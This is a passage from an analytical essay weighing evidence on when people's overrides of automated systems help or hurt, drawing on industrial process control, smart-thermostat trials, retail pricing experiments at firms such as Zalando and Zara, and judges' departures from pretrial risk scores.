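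Random samples are rare in this field, but Process Engineering mentions one, a survey of 100 large industrial sites. Only five had monitoring and control good enough for "today's competitive environment". The survey judged quality, so it does not show how many of the other 95 had switched anything off. In one extreme case, a fitter spent a day adjusting existing instruments and saved more than £250,000 a year in energy. The instruments had been wrongly adjusted for at least five years.

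### The reasons operators give

Boder runs a consultancy that installs advanced control, so he has an interest in keeping it on. But he thinks operators often have good reasons for turning it off.

One cause is a missing constraint. An MPC program applies only the limits entered into it, and it pushes the process until it reaches one of them. If operators also watch a limit that the program lacks, the controller may drive the plant towards it. The engineers may have left the limit out at the start, or it may have become important later. Boder recommends that engineers ask several operators at the design stage how they run the unit by hand, including which limits they watch and what they do when the process nears one.

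Another reason is that the model no longer matches the plant. Engineers build the model from tests on the plant, and if the plant later runs at a different feed rate, the predictions may be too large, too small or too late. A new model can also be wrong. Boder warns against trusting whatever the fitting software produces, because flow meter errors can result in a model in which the material entering a unit doesn't equal the material leaving it.

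Poor training is easier to fix. Boder has visited sites where an operator coming on shift had never seen the controller, perhaps because he had been on a long break or normally worked outside the control room. Boder considers this a legitimate reason to switch the controller off. Some operators are trained and still prefer to run the unit themselves, as some drivers dislike cruise control.

The size of a controller matters because a large one is hard to understand when something goes wrong. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, compare one big controller with several small ones. The big one can optimise the whole process, but if a setup error makes it unusable, the operator loses it for the whole process. With several small controllers, the operator can turn one off and keep the rest. When an operator removes a single valve or measurement from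 a big controller, it also recalculates all its other moves, some of which may be hard to anticipate.

Forbes and colleagues, some of whom work for Honeywell and Saudi Aramco, also explain how a correct move can look like a mistake. Their example is a paper machine with two steam-heated dryer sections and two moisture measurements. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. With two separate loops, the first moisture returns to its target, but the second stays too far off because the steam pressure in the second section reaches its limit. MPC accounts for that limit and uses the first section to help, letting the first moisture fall below its target so that the second can get closer. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may turn MPC off each time they don't understand it, and possibly leave it off for the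 rest of the shift.

In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026), Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, argues that operators are "obligated" to switch off anything whose behaviour they can't account for, since they answer for the plant's safety. He was talking about AI advisers for process control, which he says often can't explain their conclusions.

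Nash adds that operators tend to put critical or dangerous loops in manual when those loops run close to a limit, and that they often say they feel safer in control. That is another reason to expect a high $d$. But operators also use manual mode for events they know the controller handles badly. According to AIChE, manual mode is common in ethylene plants when operators swap cracking heaters or switch dryers.

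One override can also lead to another. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case in which a night operator tunes a controller to react more strongly, because the plant is running at maximum throughput and cooling water is less of a constraint at night. The day operator, who doesn't know about the change and is trying to save energy, puts the controller in manual after several alarms. This uses more energy and forces him to adjust it by hand for the rest of the shift. The log would record only the day operator's override, although the night operator's tuning led to it.

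### When the controller would do the wrong thing

Sometimes the plant's own rules require an override. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) spent more than a week formally observing refinery operations and, in *Plant + Control System + Human*, studied a fault in a catalytic cracker. One of the cracker's controllers keeps the reaction at the right temperature by opening a valve that lets in more hot catalyst whenever the temperature falls. This works as long as the air supply stays constant. If a blower failure cuts the air supply by half, the temperature falls, and adding more catalyst makes it fall further.

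Under the official procedure, the operator enters an abnormally low target temperature. The controller then detects no problem and adds no catalyst. Krebsbach and Musliner call this a "foolie". On an ordinary log it would look like a routine setpoint change with the controller in automatic throughout, even though the operator had kept the controller from adding catalyst.

Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, gave Chemical Processing a similar example. A belt broke on a fan that cools a process stream. The operator realised that the advanced control would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted its model to hold the feed steady while a crew repaired the fan, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. On the same type of unit, another operator let the controller cut the feed and afterwards could explain the cut only by saying that the controller had made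 it. The first operator's override helped, and he could make it because he knew what the controller would do.

Manual control carries its own risk of operator error. Krebsbach and Musliner describe operators who type setpoints very fast and sometimes enter "99" instead of "9". The valve begins to open at once, and even if the operator corrects the mistake immediately, the disturbance can last for hours and cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also watched operators take shortcuts, such as closing a valve in two big steps when the procedure called for half an hour of small ones. The trainer who recorded these errors did not mention them to the operators for fear of causing offense.

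Advanced control makes taking over even harder because it runs the plant close to its limits, where conditions can deteriorate quickly if one of its assumptions fails. Operators then usually switch it off and must recover from whatever state the plant is in. An operator who expects this might reasonably prefer to run the plant further from its limits all the time.

### How clamping starves an optimiser

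Clamping keeps a process away from its limits, and operators can take it far, as in Boder's refinery case. The operators at the catalytic cracker had narrowed the ranges of the variables the controllers could move and had also tightened many of the limits on the variables the controllers measured. Such limits may include product analyses, valve positions and the pressure difference that warns of flooding in a column. Boder says that operators who do this are going back to a kind of setpoint control, because each controller can only hold the process where it already is.

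A small calculation shows what this does to the optimiser, which is often a linear program, a method for finding the most profitable point within a set of limits. Suppose the program can move setpoint $i$ by up to $R_i$ in either direction, and each unit of movement in the better direction earns $c_i$. If no other limit gets in the way, the most it can add is

$$\text{gain from optimising} = \sum_i c_i R_i$$

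If operators cut every range to a tenth, the possible gain also falls to a tenth. With no range left, the optimiser cannot adjust anything, and the gain is zero. Each narrowing may have seemed harmless to the operator who made it, since the process would have behaved much the same the next day.

Boder doesn't say what started the clamping at his refinery. McKinsey describes how a similar case arose at a smelter, where poor controls let the temperature of the molten slag vary widely. If the slag got too cold, it could freeze and stop the plant, so the operators set very cautious temperature limits. These limits wasted heat, but removing them before fixing the controls would have been foolish.

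### Controllers that imitate their operators

If operators override what they find strange, a designer can make the controller behave more like them. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe a system that does this in car-part factories. A program first learns to simulate the production line. A second program, called the control policy, then learns by trial and error in the simulation which setpoints give the best product. Several candidate policies compete, and the system deploys the one with the highest score, provided it also passes a set of tests:

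$$\text{score} = 0.3\,\bar{R} + 0.2\,\bar{C}_{pk} - 0.5\,|\bar{\Delta}_{sp}|$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the reward the policy collects for staying on target and within limits. $C_{pk}$ measures how safely the product stays within its specification, calculated as the distance from the product's average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. The last term, $\bar{\Delta}_{sp}$, is the average difference between the policy's setpoints and those observed in past production. Gu and colleagues call it the operator-trust term, and it has half the total weight.

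For six months at one factory, they switched this term off. Operators overrode 23% of the deployed policies, even though all of them had met the thresholds for accuracy and $C_{pk}$. The finding fits what Boder and Forbes and colleagues say about operators, but it rests on only 15 policies, and 23% doesn't match a whole number of them (three would be 20%, four nearly 27%). Allowing for either count, a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 55%. The paper doesn't give the override rate with the term switched on, so readers can't tell how many overrides the term prevented. All its authors work for Liveline Technologies, which makes the system and paid for the work, and the figures come from the company's internal dashboards.

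Rewarding policies for imitating operators can penalize improvements. As Gu and colleagues write the formula, setpoints above and below the operators' cancel out in the average, so the penalty falls on policies that run steadily higher or lower. But MPC makes much of its money by shifting setpoints steadily towards a limit. If operators have always run an oven five degrees too cool out of caution, a policy that corrects this loses points. A policy whose setpoints differ from the operators' by 0.1 on the formula's scale loses 0.05 points and would need to raise $C_{pk}$ by 0.25 to make up for it.

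A trust term is worth including only if it gives up less of the possible gain than the overrides it prevents would. If operators override 23% of policies at random, the factory loses 23% of the possible gain, so a trust term that stopped every override would have to give up less than that. A controller that copied its operators exactly would give them nothing to override, but it would also choose no better setpoints than they do.

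Liveline's controllers have evidently not gone that far. With the term in use, the company reports an average $C_{pk}$ of 3.37 to 3.81, compared with 3.05 for well-tuned PID control. Because PID takes over whenever an operator overrides a policy, production continues and the only loss is the difference in performance between the two. Gu and colleagues don't report how well the policies would have done without the term, so readers can't work out how much it reduces performance.

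### Symptom or cause

A plant with many controllers in manual may perform badly because they are in manual, or the controllers may be bad and operators have sensibly stopped using them. Both would produce the same survey results.

The surveys give some reason to suspect that the second explanation is right. Of Desborough and Miller's 26,000 controllers, 64% were not in the open-loop class, and half of these performed only "fair" or "poor", usually because they were too sluggish or made the process swing back and forth. Starr's figures, as given in *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems*, are worse. Besides the 30% of loops in manual and the 15% with an output out of range, another 30% made the process vary more, and only 25% improved it. So more than half of the loops that were actively controlling something did harm. Putting the remaining loops in automatic without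 repairing them could easily have added to it.

McKinsey describes a similar case at a large North American paper mill that was losing a lot of money. Most operators had little faith in the advanced controls and ran the mill by hand. Several of the controls had never been set up properly, and some were useless because nobody had calibrated critical sensors. Over 12 weeks, the mill calibrated its idle controls, trained the operators, told them clearly when to use the controls, and introduced new setpoint recommendations. McKinsey reports 15% more throughput and $21 million in extra earnings. Since the mill made all these changes at once, nobody can say how much of the gain came from operators leaving the controls on.

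The order of events is clearer in Desborough and Miller's account of BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. An optimiser there was meant to push as much feed as possible through a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks down heavy oil under hydrogen. Reactor temperatures had begun to oscillate, the MPC program was often up against all its limits, and running the optimiser would have been unsafe. An outside expert updated a few of the models and changed some temperature limits, and a check of the unit found four important PID controllers badly tuned. After the repairs, the refinery turned the optimiser on and throughput rose. The refinery did lose production while the optimiser was off, but the fault lay in the control beneath it.

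Causation can also run both ways. Operators switch a badly tuned loop to manual, and a controller that nobody uses gets little maintenance. This would help explain why Shook's neglected applications fail so often, and it would make it hard to tell from a survey taken at a single moment whether the poor tuning or the disuse came first.

Nearly all the figures also come from vendors and consultants. Honeywell, Matrikon and Control Station sell products that find or fix bad loops, and Boder and McKinsey sell advice. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and several of these sources are frank about the faults of their own technology. But plants with well-run controllers have little reason to call any of them, so the figures may overstate how often controllers are run in manual or switched off.

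Comparing output in hours with the controller on and hours with it off doesn't reliably measure the controller's effect either. Suppose a controller has no effect on output, and the plant makes 100 tonnes an hour in normal conditions and 80 during upsets. If operators switched the controller off during every upset and left it on otherwise, logged output would be 25% higher with the controller on.

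*Evaluation of Improvements Resulting From the Automatic Control of Mineral Processing Operations* explains that comparing an ore-grinding circuit before and after a control system is installed gives biased results unless the ore stays the same. It recommends alternately turning the system on and off until every type of ore has passed through, or running two circuits side by side on the same ore with the new control on only one. Comparisons of manual and automatic grinding go back at least to Kelly and Gow's *A Comparison of Manual and Automatic Control of the Grinding Circuit* (1966), which studied a mine in Quebec where the controller set the feed rate by the sound of the mills. *Performance Assessments of an Advanced Control System* (2025) compared data from a Brazilian iron ore plant with the system enabled and disabled.

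Tests like these can measure $g$, the benefit of running a controller. They don't measure how much of that benefit is lost when operators override it, because engineers decide when the controller is off, and operators would choose different moments. To measure that loss, a plant would have to let operators override a working controller in some randomly chosen weeks and prevent them in others, with exceptions for safety. No plant appears to have published such a trial, and the nearest randomised evidence comes from home thermostats.

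## Field experiments in which people could overrule the machine

A smart thermostat heats and cools a house on a schedule the household sets in advance, but anyone who feels cold can override it at the wall or from a phone. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) describe two experiments that measured how much energy these thermostats save in ordinary Californian homes. They found no overall saving distinguishable from zero.

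Between July 2012 and February 2013, recruiters signed up 1,385 households in places such as malls and festivals. A random half were offered a free, professionally installed Honeywell thermostat, and the others kept the thermostat they had. Of the households that got the offer, 73% had the thermostat successfully installed, 19% declined, and the rest had technical problems. Meters recorded electricity use hourly and gas use daily for 18 months.

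Californian energy providers justify their spending on such devices with engineering estimates. For homes like these, the estimates predicted savings of 1.3% of all electricity and 4.0% of all gas. (Manufacturers advertised 10% to 23%, but only of the energy for heating and cooling.) The last column gives the range of true effects that would fit the data, calculated from the standard errors that Brandon and colleagues report:

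| | Predicted change | Measured change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | −3.9% to +3.7% |
| Gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | −2.2% to +5.6% |

The gas result contradicts the engineers' prediction. The electricity result is less decisive, because a saving of 1.3% lies well inside the range. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed estimate rules out the electricity prediction too, but the standard error they report is too large to support that claim.

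These results are causal because the households that got the offer were chosen at random. Brandon and colleagues compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, rather than comparing only the accepters with the control group, because households that accepted may have differed from those that refused. They then attributed the whole difference to the 73% who ended up with a thermostat. For example, if the offer had cut average use by 0.73%, the thermostat itself would have cut use by 1%.

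An average of zero could hide savings at particular times, so they also looked at hot and cold days, weekdays and weekends, and each hour of the day. They found almost no savings. The main exception was 18 days when the utility asked customers to save power, on which homes with the thermostat used 4% less electricity. There was no such effect when the state's grid operator issued alerts, and with so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

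### Did overriding use up the savings?

Brandon and colleagues also analysed nearly four million events logged by the thermostats in 372 homes. Almost every household programmed a schedule, usually on the day of installation, and the schedules were frugal. The average heating setting was 64°F, compared with the 68°F recommended by the US Department of Energy, and the average cooling setting was 79°F, compared with a recommended 78°F. But households overrode their own schedules 1.7 times a day, usually to use more energy by making the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Brandon and colleagues conclude that people undid the savings because they were uncomfortable in the moment.

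That is plausible, but the experiment randomised thermostats, not overrides. Giving people a thermostat they could override saved no measurable energy, but the trial didn't test what the same thermostat would have saved if nobody had touched it. It therefore measured only the realised gain in the gain formula. Overriding may have cancelled a real advantage, or the advantage may never have existed.

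The engineers' baseline may be unrealistic. The simplest simulations compare a perfectly programmed smart thermostat with an ordinary one kept at a constant temperature, but many people turn an ordinary thermostat down by hand when they go out. Some of the logged overrides also look harmless. A few households scheduled about 55°F for the day, which practically turns the heating off, and overrode it whenever they got home, as a thrifty person with an old thermostat would do by hand.

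To test their explanation, Brandon and colleagues divided the northern Californian households by behaviour. Those that scheduled more temperature changes than the median household used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less, close to what manufacturers promise. The tenth that overrode most often used 32% more, but households that overrode less than the median did not use significantly less gas than the control group.

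Brandon and colleagues warn against treating these comparisons as causal, because the households sorted themselves into groups after receiving the thermostat. A couple who had a baby that winter, for example, would probably override the schedule more often and burn more gas, but they would have burned more gas with the old thermostat too. The timing makes the problem worse, because the meter readings in northern California began on the first day of recruitment, in July. The period before installation was therefore mostly summer, and any household that heats a lot in winter would show a large increase afterwards.

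The same analysis shows how strong such sorting can be. Households that were offered the thermostat but do not appear in the log used 12% more gas than the control group. They include the households that refused the thermostat or couldn't have it installed, and it could not have raised gas use in those homes.

Saving energy is also only part of what people want from heating. Someone who turns up the thermostat because she is cold uses more gas to be comfortable, and she may be quite right to do so. Her override counts as a loss in the trial because the trial measured energy use.

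### Households that left the automation alone

In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) randomly encouraged households to turn on a feature of a thermostat they already owned. The feature cut back the air conditioning during the most expensive hours of the afternoon and let the house get warmer than people liked. Air conditioning use in those hours fell, and households seldom overrode the feature when they were uncomfortable.

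Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, studied households in three programmes for reducing electricity use at peak times, and randomised when each household's peak events took place. Households whose reduction was fully automatic cut their use five times as much as those that had to do something themselves. An app that let people control their appliances made no difference if they still had to take action. The automated households could opt out of an event, but they had to take action to do so.

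Electricity pricing may explain part of the difference from the Californian trial. More than 90% of households in that trial paid by how much electricity they used, not by when they used it, so an override on a hot afternoon cost no more than one at midnight. The customers Blonz and colleagues studied saved money by tolerating a few warm hours.

### A retailer that ignored its buyers in some stores

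*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment in which a company that sells replacement car parts randomised whether overrides took effect.

The company had a program that forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and past sales. It flagged parts that sold badly so that the store could reuse the shelf space. The company's buyers, whom the paper calls merchants, could reject a flag and keep the part. According to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from Kushwaha's employer, George Mason University, the merchants rejected more than half of the program's choices.

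For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Stores that followed the overrides earned 5.77% less profit than stores that followed the program's recommendations. Because the assignment was random, the difference can't be due to buyers stepping in at stores or in months that were already doing badly. Comparisons of a plant's output under automatic and manual control have that problem.

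For parts that had only recently come onto the market, however, the buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The company lost overall because the vast majority of its parts were in the mature or declining stage, where overrides reduced profit.

A new part has no sales history, so the program had little to base a forecast on, but the buyers could ask suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturers therefore know early which parts are wearing out. They also supply the retailer, and Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers exchange such information all the time.

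George Mason University describes a possible division of labour in which buyers choose which products the company stocks and the program sets how many go to each store. Buyers would still contribute what they learn from suppliers, but would no longer have to judge each product store by store.

### Blocked discounts at Zalando

Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, lets an algorithm set most of its prices. For each product and country, the algorithm forecasts weekly sales at 15 possible discounts and chooses the discounts that should earn the most while meeting a revenue target. Category managers can override the algorithm, but only to lower a price further. A category, such as "Men's Tall Boots", contains about 39,000 products on average. On a given day, managers overrode about 7% of prices, and those products brought in 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit.

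*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on these overrides. Three of the four authors worked at Zalando. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers began with overrides they expected to do badly. They predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and took the worse half, which covered about 125,000 combinations of product and country. They sorted the products into groups of similar items and randomised whole groups, because a discount on one pair of boots can take sales from another. In the treatment groups, they blocked the managers' overrides for 15 days without the managers' knowledge.

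Prices in the treatment groups were roughly a third higher than they would otherwise have been. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because the base was small. Huelden and colleagues mention that with the managers' prices, half of the sample would have made a profit and the other half a loss, and the two partly cancel out. The experiment also lasted only fifteen days, which was too short to include later sales of the remaining clothes, perhaps at a bigger discount.

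The second experiment blocked every override, good or bad, for a random selection of products in eight countries over 13 days. It covered 650,000 products. For those that managers had wanted to reprice, the results were as follows:

| Overrides blocked | Change in sales | Change in profit | 95% range for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −39% | −12.7% | −29% to +4% |
| Worse half by predicted margin | −27% | +10.5% | −9% to +30% |
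| Better half by predicted margin | −50% | −32.1% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking all the managers' discounts probably lost Zalando money, although the estimated range includes a small gain. The effect on profit is clear only for the better half of the discounts, where blocking them reduced profit. If the central estimates are right, blocking the better half cost Zalando about four times as much as it gained by blocking the worse half.

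The worse half of the overrides in this experiment were the same kind that the first experiment blocked, yet profit rose by only 10.5% here, and that could be chance. One likely reason is that the managers' discounts were smaller this time. Blocking them raised prices by about 15%, compared with roughly a third before. The 237% figure is therefore a poor guide to what Zalando would gain by routinely blocking weak overrides.

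Huelden and colleagues suggest two reasons why the overrides differed so much in quality. Managers apply the same discount in every country, even if a coat sells well in one and badly in another, whereas the algorithm can set a separate discount for each. When the experiments blocked the overrides, prices varied more between countries. But managers follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is going out of fashion before the sales data show it.

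The better overrides may also have worked because managers can go beyond the guardrails on Zalando's algorithm, which limit how large a discount can be and how fast a price can change from week to week. Since the ranking used the company's own forecasts, an override in the better half was one that the forecasts already favoured. In some of these cases the manager may have known nothing that wasn't already in the forecast. The experiments can't separate the effect of exceeding the guardrails from that of managers' knowledge of fashion. If guardrails are the main reason, Zalando could get some of the same benefit by loosening them wherever the forecast is reliable.

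### Price advice at Zara

Caro and Gallien worked with Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, to design software that only recommended clearance prices to managers (*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, 2011). They tested it in a controlled experiment in Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, and it raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. Zara then introduced the software in other countries and left the final decision to the manager responsible for each country.

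*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined how Zara's managers used software that recommended clearance prices. In the winter clearance of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where a franchise owned them. Managers often cut a price that the software had recommended leaving alone.

Before the software arrived, managers marked down whatever they didn't expect to sell out by the end of the clearance. That clears the shelves, but it can earn less than keeping the price up and accepting some leftover stock. The managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so the company wasn't rewarding them for clearing stock at the expense of revenue. They seem to have kept their old rule out of habit. The longer an item would take to sell out, the more likely they were to reject the software's price. In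 countries with Zara's own stores, managers also rejected more recommendations when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers, if anything, rejected fewer.

Zara responded by changing the display. Showing managers the revenue they were earning had no significant effect by itself. After Zara added a reference figure to help them judge whether that revenue was good, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points.

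IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that revenue was lower for managers who deviated more often. This association could arise without any bad decisions, for instance if managers in weak markets were quicker to cut prices. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the software's prices were good, but it doesn't measure the value of the later overrides, since nobody randomised those.

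### A model of each salesperson

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, worked with an American metals dealer that sells mostly aluminium to small and medium-sized industrial firms. The dealer has no price list, and its salespeople set a price for each order. For each of the 17 salespeople, the researchers built a statistical model that predicted the price that person would normally charge, based on factors such as the order's weight, the cost of the metal and the customer's history. Each model contained no expertise beyond the salesperson's own, but it was more consistent because its prices didn't rise or fall after the salesperson had a good day.

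Over eight working days, the salesperson handling each order first entered a price. For about 60% of orders, chosen at random, an email then showed the model's price, and the salesperson could accept it, keep the original or choose another. For the other orders, the email left out the model's price, so the salesperson had a chance to reconsider in both groups. Profit per item was $105.11 with the recommendation and $94.16 without it, a difference of about 11%.

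Few salespeople took the advice. Those who saw the model's price moved theirs towards it in 19.48% of cases, and those who couldn't see it did so in 14.05%. The recommendation therefore changed the direction of only about five prices in a hundred. If these alone produced the extra $10.95 per item, each must have added about $200, over twice the average profit on an item. When the salesperson left the price unchanged, customers accepted 51.9% of offers in the group with recommendations and 45.4% in the other, although a recommendation shouldn't affect acceptance if the price stays the same. Some of the 11% gain was probably luck, or the emails influenced sales in a way the researchers didn't measure.

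The dealer did not let the model set prices by itself, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated the effect on profit. Using the model for every order would raise profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's own prices. A mixed system, which sends some orders to the model and others to a person, would raise it by 7.8%. The mixed system tends to leave people the complicated orders, those with many items or metal that needs cutting.

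### What people know and the model doesn't

In 1954, Paul Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule a good statistical model. Suppose the model reliably predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. If he broke his leg that morning and the model has no data on legs, anyone who knows about the accident will make the better prediction. Psychologists call this the "broken-leg" problem, and it arises when the person has private information, meaning facts that the system lacks.

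The car-parts buyers had such information from their suppliers. The aluminium salespeople could get it by telephone, for example by noticing that a customer was in a hurry and would pay more. When they changed a price in the opposite direction to the model's advice, customers accepted 52% to 60% of the offers. In the group without recommendations, customers accepted only 26% to 43% of the prices that moved away from what the model would have advised. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer think that salespeople who had seen the advice and still went against it probably had a good reason, but they add that this is speculation because the salespeople chose these cases themselves.

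People also believe they have private information when they don't. Several of the salespeople told the researchers that the tool might help their colleagues, but that their own customers were different. They followed the model less after a day when many customers had said yes, although one day's sales reveal little about the next day's order. At Zara, managers rejected the software's prices because of stock figures that were already in the software.

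A company therefore can't identify the good overrides by asking people how sure they are. It can use facts known before the decision, such as a product's age at the car-parts retailer or the predicted margin at Zalando. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, similarly reports that managers' overrides improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but could make forecasts worse when other people in the business put pressure on the managers.

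The trials show that overriding can reduce the gain from automation, but not that it cancels it. The average override reduced profit at the car-parts retailer. The average thermostat override used more energy, though nobody has measured how much of the promised saving it removed. At Zalando the average override may well have been profitable. In both retail experiments a recognisable group of overrides was worth keeping. This group covered a small minority of the car parts, since few of them are new, but about half of the overrides at Zalando.

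Two-week experiments are also too short to show how overrides affect what the algorithm learns. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper that one of its experts co-wrote, points out that an override changes the sales data the algorithm uses for its next recommendations. This could make them worse, as when a manager discounts every coat in November and leaves the algorithm with no evidence of how coats sell at full price, or better, as when a buyer insists on stocking a new part and so creates the sales history the algorithm lacked.

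### Rare and severe harm

Randomised trials suit profit and energy use, which can be measured continuously in every store and home, but they can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose that the car-parts buyers' right to override, besides costing 5.77% of profit every year, occasionally prevented a mistake that would have cost ten years' profit. The right would pay for itself if, without it, such mistakes would happen more often than once in about 173 years. At that rate, a 12-month trial would have less than a 1% chance of including one, so the company would nearly always conclude that it should ignore its buyers.

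The outcome measure can also count a harm as a benefit. Suppose an automatic schedule lets the pipes freeze in one home in 1,000 each winter, and an override would have prevented it. A trial with about 500 thermostats would more likely than not include no such case in one winter. If it did include one, the unheated house would use less gas, which would count as a saving.

Companies also design these experiments to limit risk. Zalando started with the overrides it expected to miss least and kept the algorithm's guardrails in place throughout. The metals dealer let the model advise but not decide, and the researchers left out orders above 8,000 pounds, which managers often priced. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude many of the situations in which a human veto might have prevented a large loss.

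A wrong override led to an unnecessary discount or an unused part in stock, and a wrong decision by the algorithm had much the same result. Both kinds of mistake had similar, modest costs, so averages are a reasonable way to judge a policy. Where a missed danger does far more harm than a needless intervention, overseers could still be worth employing even if their overrides lose a little money on an ordinary day.

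Automated pricing has also gone wrong without human supervision. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention programs that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook was priced at $23 million. In another case, software priced thousands of products at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000.

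## Court and child welfare records of good and bad overrides

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail receives a risk score and a recommendation. The score usually comes from a simple points system based on the person's age and criminal record. The judge is free to ignore it. A bad override can jail a harmless person or free someone who goes on to commit a violent crime, so mistakes do far more harm here than in clothing or car parts.

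*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation was to detain if the new-arrest score was 6 and to release otherwise, often with regular check-ins. The report also contained facts that the scores left out, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

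Judges released 54% of the defendants the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released, for an overall override rate of 18%. These figures are based on whether defendants got out, so those who couldn't pay bail count as detained. Some overrides may therefore have been unintended, because the judge expected the defendant to pay.

### Overrides that nobody can score

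When a judge releases someone against the recommendation, the court finds out whether that person misses a hearing or gets arrested. It can't find out what someone detained against the recommendation would have done, so nobody can simply count how many of those detentions were false overrides. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes are visible.

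*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, explains why it is unsafe to assume that the people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Judges also act on facts that the score leaves out, so the people they detain may be riskier than their scores suggest.

We can learn almost nothing from the records about how many judges did worse than the algorithm without assuming something about how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of such judges under the two most extreme assumptions, that all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved or that none would, and found that it could be anything from 0% to 98%.

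Overrides towards release are easier to follow up but still hard to evaluate. High-risk defendants released against the recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be rearrested than low-risk defendants released in line with it. The overrides may still have been right, since the judges may have picked the safest people in the high-risk group, and most of those people may have attended court and avoided rearrest.

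### Comparing judges who saw similar defendants

The city's judges worked in rotating shifts, and each defendant went to whoever was on duty. Strict and lenient judges working the same kind of shift should therefore have seen similar defendants on average. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it has much the same effect as assigning defendants at random.

Comparing judges whose groups of defendants are alike avoids part of the selective labels problem. If one judge released everybody, we could see how often that whole group misbehaved, and the same rate would apply to the other judges' defendants. Several judges came close to releasing everybody. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for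 all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate the misconduct rate if the court had released only those people.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

$R_j$ is the share of defendants that judge $j$ released, and $M_j$ is the share of those released defendants who misbehaved. $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is the estimated misconduct rate if the court had released the same number of people in order of their scores, lowest first. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky, but wants to jail fewer people, would get a $\Delta_j$ of zero. A positive value means the judge was worse than the algorithm at telling who was risky.

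On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 78% to 100% for the 90% estimate and 41% to 97% for the 69% estimate. About six judges beat the algorithm, but the data were too noisy to identify reliably which ones. The differences between judges weren't just luck, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

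Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, yet the estimated rate if everyone were released is only 14.7%. Strangely, these figures imply that only about 9% of detained defendants would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those the judges released. The margin of error on the 14.7% is wide enough that the rate among detained defendants could instead be about 20%, but even then four out of five would not have misbehaved.

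The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the line extends correctly to 100%. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The second assumption is that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city allows them no other aim, but they might care more about violence than about missed court dates. Counting only violent arrests, or weighting each offence by its cost to society, gave similar results.

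The method evaluates a judge's decisions as a whole and can't show whether an individual override was good. A judge with a poor average may still have made some excellent overrides.

### What the better judges did

How often a judge overrode the algorithm had no statistically significant relationship with how well the judge did. A court that tried to find its good judges by their override rates would have failed. (The pattern isn't universal. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode a test more often ended up with worse hires.)

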